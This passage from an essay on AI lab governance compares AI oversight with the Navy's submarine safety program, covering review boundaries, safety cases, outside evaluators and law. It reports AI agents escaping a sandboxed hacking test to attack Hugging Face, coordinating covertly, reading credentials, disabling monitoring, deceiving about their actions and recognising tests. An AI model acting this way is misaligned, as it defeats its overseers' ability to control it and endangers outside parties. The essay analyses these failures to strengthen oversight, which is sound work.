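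| Share of changes inside the boundary | Changes to review | Hours a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 3% | 300 | 600 | 6 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 60 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 |

A large AI company could easily afford six reviewers and probably 60, although it might struggle to find 60 people who understand the code well enough. Reviewing would have to be their main job. The median reviewer in He and colleagues' study commented on only about three pull requests a month, and at that rate it would take 100 people to review 300 changes in a month.

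Review time also grows with output. If the number of changes rose 3.1-fold, as it did at that company, review would take 1,860 hours instead of 600. To get back to 600, managers could shrink the boundary from 3% of changes to just under 1%, or cut each review from two hours to 39 minutes. Either could look like an efficiency improvement, so the people under pressure to ship shouldn't make that decision.

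A narrow boundary is only safe if the company sorts changes correctly. If 0.5% of the 9,700 changes outside the boundary could affect a grader or a monitor, about 48 misplaced changes a month would not be checked under the strict rules. Reviewing a random 1% of the outside changes would take another 194 hours a month. That sample would have a 38% chance of including at least one misplaced change in a given month, and a 95% chance over six months. If the reviewer recognised even one, the company would have good reason to re-examine the boundary.

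### Why a model is harder to certify than a weld

Engineers know how welds fail and can measure their strength, but no agreed test shows that an AI model is safe. A record can prove that a grader never received a chain of thought, but without such a test nobody knows what the final form should require. Companies are still debating what to measure. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI can surpass human abilities, and show that their safeguards are good enough before building anything more powerful. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. That seems closer to measuring how capable a model is than how well its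 safeguards work.

Existing tests also miss some failures. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model designed for long tasks, then paused access after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used those failures to build new tests. It was right to do so, but the old test results could have been complete and honestly reported without revealing the problem, like the pressure-test records for Thresher's brazed joints.

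Even a relevant test can't easily rule out rare failures. If a model completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its serious failure rate is below one in 1,000. At a million similar tasks a day, it could still have nearly 1,000 serious failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones.

Evidence about models also goes out of date quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the newer model was more deceptive about what it had done and more willing to go beyond its instructions. Anyone who had used the older model's results to judge the newer one would have been wrong. Model files don't corrode, and a company can run many identical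 copies of a model it has tested, but the evidence becomes less relevant when someone gives the model new tools or a new kind of work.

An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 20% do. Published measurements of how often models share mistakes in code review are hard to find. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. But it describes that code as the work of its engineers, so the estimate may not apply to code that Claude wrote. The company also uses a Claude judge to decide whether Claude succeeded at its coding tasks. A model from another developer, conventional testing tools and people reading a random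 sample would make the checking more independent.

Inspecting a weld doesn't change it, but a model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in real use. Good results are then weaker evidence, and repeating the test doesn't fix the problem. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI advises tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds for blocking further work. That is sensible, although the tracking may miss cases where a model recognises a test without showing it.

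### Certifying the process instead

A company that can't certify that a model is safe can still certify how it trained and tested the model. A process certificate would list which data and graders the company used, which tests it ran, who approved each step and which objections remained. If a grader turned out to be faulty, the company could use these records to find every model the grader had affected, much as Newport News found Ruks's welds. People may take proof that the company followed the process as proof that the model is safe, so the certificate should state plainly what it doesn't cover.

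An AI company could also set requirements for the systems around a model, similar to the Navy's rule that steering software must never override the crew. For example, it could require that a person can always stop a training run, or that the run has no connection to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training without live internet access as the responsible approach for frontier models, and says the company has its strongest models try to break out of the systems that contain them. These attempts are perhaps the closest thing at an AI company to a pressure test. But water pressure at a given depth doesn't increase over time, while a later model may find a way out that earlier ones missed.

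For risks that no simple requirement covers, the usual proposal is a safety case, the kind of argument that BAE Systems wrote for the Nimrod. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such a case to a given context. This matters because an argument that relies on the model having no internet access no longer holds once customers connect it to their email.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines cover how to train, contain and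 monitor models, and include written dissents, approval by senior leaders, audits and an account of the remaining risks. They apply only to this kind of training, not to the model's use by staff or customers. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

thezvi thinks these guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts that they would add up to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. One of his worries is their reliance on lists of risks. A list can only include dangers that somebody has thought of, and the July failures were new to OpenAI.

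Leveson, who admires SUBSAFE, has a more basic objection to safety cases. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest, so engineers should look for evidence that it is unsafe. The Nimrod's safety case is a good example, because the people who worked on it already believed the aircraft was safe.

Leveson's objection is strong, but a company can partly meet it by assigning a second team to prove the safety case wrong and rewarding that team for what it finds. This would work well for the claim that the grader never receives a chain of thought, because the second team could search the logs and a single counterexample would disprove the claim. It works less well for the claim that the model won't deceive its users. If the second team finds no deception, the model may be honest, or the team may have looked in the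 wrong places. The file should therefore record what the team tried and how long it spent, so that later readers can judge how strongly its failure to find deception supports the claim.

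## Do AI labs have the institutional features that kept the Navy's checking intact?

A complete file on a model's training is of little use if nobody can hold the model back when the file shows a problem. The best-supported explanation for why the Navy's checking lasted is that a missing certificate stops the ship. OpenAI had no such rule in July 2026, when about 700 of its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a hacking test that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet.

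OpenAI had plenty of warning before the attack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, compiled a timeline largely from the company's own disclosures. From 12 May, agents that should have been working separately were exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, and the attack came within a week. The monitors that read models' chains of thought weren't running on these tests.

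Testing continued unless somebody decided to interrupt it, whereas in the Navy, anyone who wants to dive in a submarine with a lapsed inspection must first ask for a waiver.

### Who can stop a model?

OpenAI does have a body that can require safeguards and halt a release. This Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI accept it when the company restructured in October 2025. On safety questions, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

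The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. His testimony is more convincing because it appears in a report by OpenAI's critics. But the critics also found no public sign that the committee's part-time members have any dedicated staff. And by September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the board of the business, so almost everyone who would have to back the committee against the business was also helping to run it.

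Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the committee heard about the warnings in May and June. A veto does little good if the person who holds it doesn't hear bad news, which is why Naval Reactors has so many people write to its director.

OpenAI's managers have also stopped work themselves. In August they paused some training and testing of GPT-6 Astra because it might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, and restarted their largest training run on 28 August. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests.

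Shelving a finished model is a sacrifice, and it counts against the view that labs will always release their models. But GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so OpenAI could manage without its successor, much as the Navy could manage without USS Boise. The managers who imposed the pauses could also end them. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, said the company would update the document before any model reached a critical level. OpenAI designated Astra as critical without having made that update, and had to work out the safeguards as it went along.

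Anthropic has moved further from a fixed rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change has a reasonable argument behind it, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But in a close race, when the pressure to skip safeguards is greatest, no company has a significant lead, so if every company adopted the same condition, none would have to pause.

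### Who writes the requirements?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies that had published rules for handling severe risks. Like SUBSAFE's rules, these cover fairly few hazards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These hazards are much broader than SUBSAFE's concern with keeping water out, though, and the labs have no boundary book that shows whether the rules apply to a given piece of code.

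More importantly, each company writes its own rules and can rewrite them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for breaking it. This gives the rules some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI responded with a weaker document than its existing Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework covers models that only staff use and commits OpenAI to stopping development at critical capability levels. The newer framework, the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties, largely covers models released to customers and omits that commitment.

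A Navy program manager in a hurry can't replace the SUBSAFE manual with a shorter one, but an AI company can shorten its own safety policy as long as it publishes the new version.

### The outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman each promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Before these promises, outsiders had mostly tested models and reviewed documents the companies gave them.

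Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to get "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

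According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company signed up four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is limited, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own isn't comparable to an employee's.

| Evaluator | What it may see | Limits on publishing | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems | Narrow redactions | METR takes no payment |
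| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training records and staff | Redactions; limits on using what staff say | Unclear |

Refusing payment removes one obvious conflict of interest. METR's *Featured Research* says it accepts no compensation for this work, although companies supply access and free use of their models. According to its METR funding update, it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need the labs' money. But it still needs their permission, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and may not invite back one that annoys them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet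 safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, doubts that evaluators have a lasting business model. A levy on every lab could fund inspectors that the labs don't choose.

An embedded evaluator can still publish critical findings. In May, before it had this access, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and badly worded staff survey. A shipyard, however, has to resolve a serious audit finding before a submarine can proceed. METR's finding placed no such hold on Anthropic, and none of the evaluators announced in the autumn appears to have the power to stop training or a release.

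Readers also have to take a lot on trust. METR's first major assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Naval Reactors also keeps its safety analyses secret, but the civilian nuclear regulator reads them. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's unredacted report and can halt a release.

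### Can staff talk to the evaluators?

Colleagues exposed most of the Navy's known cheating, which suggests that evaluators need to hear from staff at least as much as they need documents. OpenAI's arrangement looks weakest here. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI says the evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

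Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi quotes Apollo as saying it may disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. That protection is useful, but readers can't do much with the knowledge that OpenAI declined to confirm an unnamed fact.

Before the announcement, OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two had been the technical contact for the outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and frightened employees are unlikely to report a skipped test, whatever the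 reason for the firings. Portsmouth's union agreement was meant to prevent this kind of fear.

Naval Reactors also operated on a larger scale. It permanently kept about 70 of its own people at each of its two laboratories, whereas METR has six people at Anthropic and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks.

### What the law requires

The accord is voluntary, and President Trump has praised AI executives for their "self-policing", so the government seems unlikely to punish a company that quietly drops its evaluators. States have tried to require more. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028. California's SB 813 was drafted to let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Its AB 1405 was drafted to make AI auditors register with the state, which would help customers distinguish real auditors from consultants who only fill in a checklist.

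A yearly audit is better suited to checking an organisation than a model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a dozen models could appear between audits. The Navy avoids this problem by also certifying each submarine.

The European Union has the clearest legal power to stop a company from offering a model. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it directly or through independent experts, require the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act mainly concerns models on the European market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing that involved an unreleased model, so withdrawing a model from sale wouldn't have prevented the attack.

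Deadlines can weaken a government check as well. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed American framework under which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but couldn't block it. If CAISI didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. Understaffing at CAISI would therefore make releases easier, whereas a Navy submarine stays in port until its inspectors finish. Congress could write the Navy's rule into law in a single sentence, but it would then have to give CAISI enough staff to avoid delaying every company's releases for months.

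California is trying to impose discipline after the fact. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. A court may take years to rule on the allegations.

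### Rivals, outsiders and insurers

The Navy pays for its own checking, and its own sailors drown if the checking fails. An AI company also pays for its own delays, but much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a month of extra testing costs a company $1 billion in lost sales and cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident by two percentage points. The testing is worth $2 billion to society. But if the company would pay for only 10% of the damage, the testing is worth just $200 million to the company, which will be tempted to skip it. The company would have to bear at least half the damage for the testing to make financial sense.

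An AI lab that takes an extra month over a model can lose customers and investors to competitors, a risk that a shipyard building submarines for the Navy doesn't face. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money creates pressure to keep up with rivals.

AI executives also don't go on anything like a sea trial, where a shipyard manager's life depends on the submarine's valves working at test depth. Labs do try new models on their own staff, and OpenAI was itself affected when its agents read hundreds of the company's stored credentials before attacking anyone else. But nobody's life depended on the sandbox. Some AI researchers think a future system could kill everyone, including its makers, but that danger feels remote and their colleagues dispute it, so it is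 probably a weaker incentive to check carefully than an upcoming dive.

Private firms can accept such checking. America's competing power companies let their industry's institute inspect their reactors for decades, with an insurer and a regulator behind it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. It notes that American courts don't always excuse a company because its competitors are equally careless. In 1932, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for lacking a working radio, although most tugboats lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. On this reasoning, a lab that skipped a cheap and well-known test couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody else ran it.

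Kierans and colleagues also suggest capping the liability of companies that earn a safety certificate, to encourage applications. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of nuclear power companies. A cap makes insurance possible, but it could undo some of the benefit. If the cap were $10 billion, the company in the example above would again bear only 10% of a $100 billion accident. The certificate's requirements would then have to provide most of the pressure for safety that fear of ruin provides now, so its issuer would need to be strict.

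The comparison with power companies is encouraging but incomplete. Power companies could share lessons about valves and training without giving away an advantage, but AI evaluators often most need the details that a lab's rivals would most like to have. AI companies also seem to have no common insurer that could require inspections as a condition of coverage. However, they may be acquiring a shared reputation. If the public starts to blame every lab for one lab's accident, the others will have a reason to press the careless lab to improve, as the power companies did after Three Mile Island.

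### Would the Navy's practices survive the move?

People who write about AI risk cite SUBSAFE fairly often, usually with approval. *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site by a former spacecraft test engineer, recommends its questioning attitude and its checks and balances to developers of general-purpose AI. It also says that Scorpion was lost because schedule pressure had left it uncertified, which is more than the evidence supports. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a more technical account and praises the program's fixed requirements and verifiable evidence. But it describes the separation of powers as keeping design, materials, and fabrication and testing independently checkable, whereas the Navy separates the people responsible for the deadline, the requirements and the audits. A lab that followed the paper's description could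 keep excellent records and still leave a single manager free to ignore them.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that writers on domestic safety regulation are also generally optimistic that AI can build on proven nuclear frameworks. One of their proposals is "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that a risk is below a set threshold before going ahead. Like SUBSAFE, this would put the burden of proof on those claiming that a system is safe, but it would require a way to measure the risk, which no one has.

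Some people who work on AI safety expect instead that most practices from high-reliability organisations won't transfer and will decay into ritual. Pilots and surgeons can use checklists because their fields know which steps matter. If an AI lab copies an expensive procedure that doesn't fit its research, engineers will start skipping parts of it. Usually nothing bad will happen, so skipping them will come to seem normal, and the procedure will reassure outsiders while checking very little. Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. It happened to SUBSAFE in the 1980s, even though its requirements suited submarines well.

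This argument is persuasive about detailed procedures but less so about the power to refuse. A lab doesn't need a complete science of AI safety to enforce a rule that no hacking test may run while its monitors are off. Even the sceptics tend to expect a few practices to carry over, such as reporting mistakes without fear and making it easy for junior staff to challenge senior staff.

Culture may be the slowest feature for AI labs to copy. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), following the sociologist Susan Silbey, warns against treating culture like an operating system that engineers can install. It describes culture as what makes it legitimate for a junior pilot to override a senior one. Submariners agree that flooding kills, but AI researchers disagree about which dangers are real, so a junior researcher who objects may first have to convince colleagues that there is a danger at all.

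Genesis Health System, which runs hospitals in Iowa, reported that it took eight or nine years to cut its serious safety events to zero after adopting ideas from high-reliability organisations. It counted only departures from its own standard of care, so it may have missed other errors. Few people at AI labs expect to have eight years before their models become much more dangerous.

Even good management can't remove another difference, which is that an AI model may be able to subvert its own assessment, while a submarine or reactor can't. The Navy has had to deal with dishonest inspectors, but never with equipment that deceived them. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from a research institute that is very pessimistic about AI, argues that the labs fall short even of the standards in mature fields, where the thing being assessed can't subvert the assessment.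 According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

This is a reason for AI labs to adopt more of the Navy's separation between projects and the people who check them. If a model can interfere with its own monitors, the company needs monitors that the model can't reach and people outside the project who notice when the alerts stop. It also needs to preserve the evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had crashed, it wiped the agents' message board as a side effect.

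### The features compared

The ratings below describe the leading American AI companies in late 2026. A feature is rated "partial" if only one company has it, or if it exists on paper but can't be enforced.

| Feature | Status | What exists | What would supply the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing approval stops the work | Partial | OpenAI's committee can halt a release; the EU can restrict a model on its market | A rule that training, testing and release stop when a check is missing or late |
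| Requirements kept apart from the deadline | Partial | Published policies, which each company can rewrite | An outside body that sets the minimum and alone grants waivers |
| Separate checking office | Partial | Evaluators working by invitation, mostly in short pilots | Permanent inspectors, paid through a levy, whom any employee may approach |
| Few hazards covered | Present | Short lists of severe risks | More precise, testable requirements for each risk |
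| Legal protection and long term in office | Partial | OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general | Fixed terms and dedicated staff, set by law |
| Regular training on past disasters | Absent, as far as is public | Published reports on the Hugging Face attack | A yearly course for everyone, including executives |
| Evidence kept for life | Partial | Company records, with no common standard | Logs that neither staff nor models can erase |
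| Decision-makers go on trials | Absent | Staff use new models first | Personal liability, or pay that executives lose after an accident |
| Long-lived technology | Absent | New models within weeks | Nothing obvious; approval that expires with each new model would help |
| One customer and no cheaper rival | Absent | Voluntary accord among competitors | The same legal minimum for every rival, backed by a regulator and insurers |
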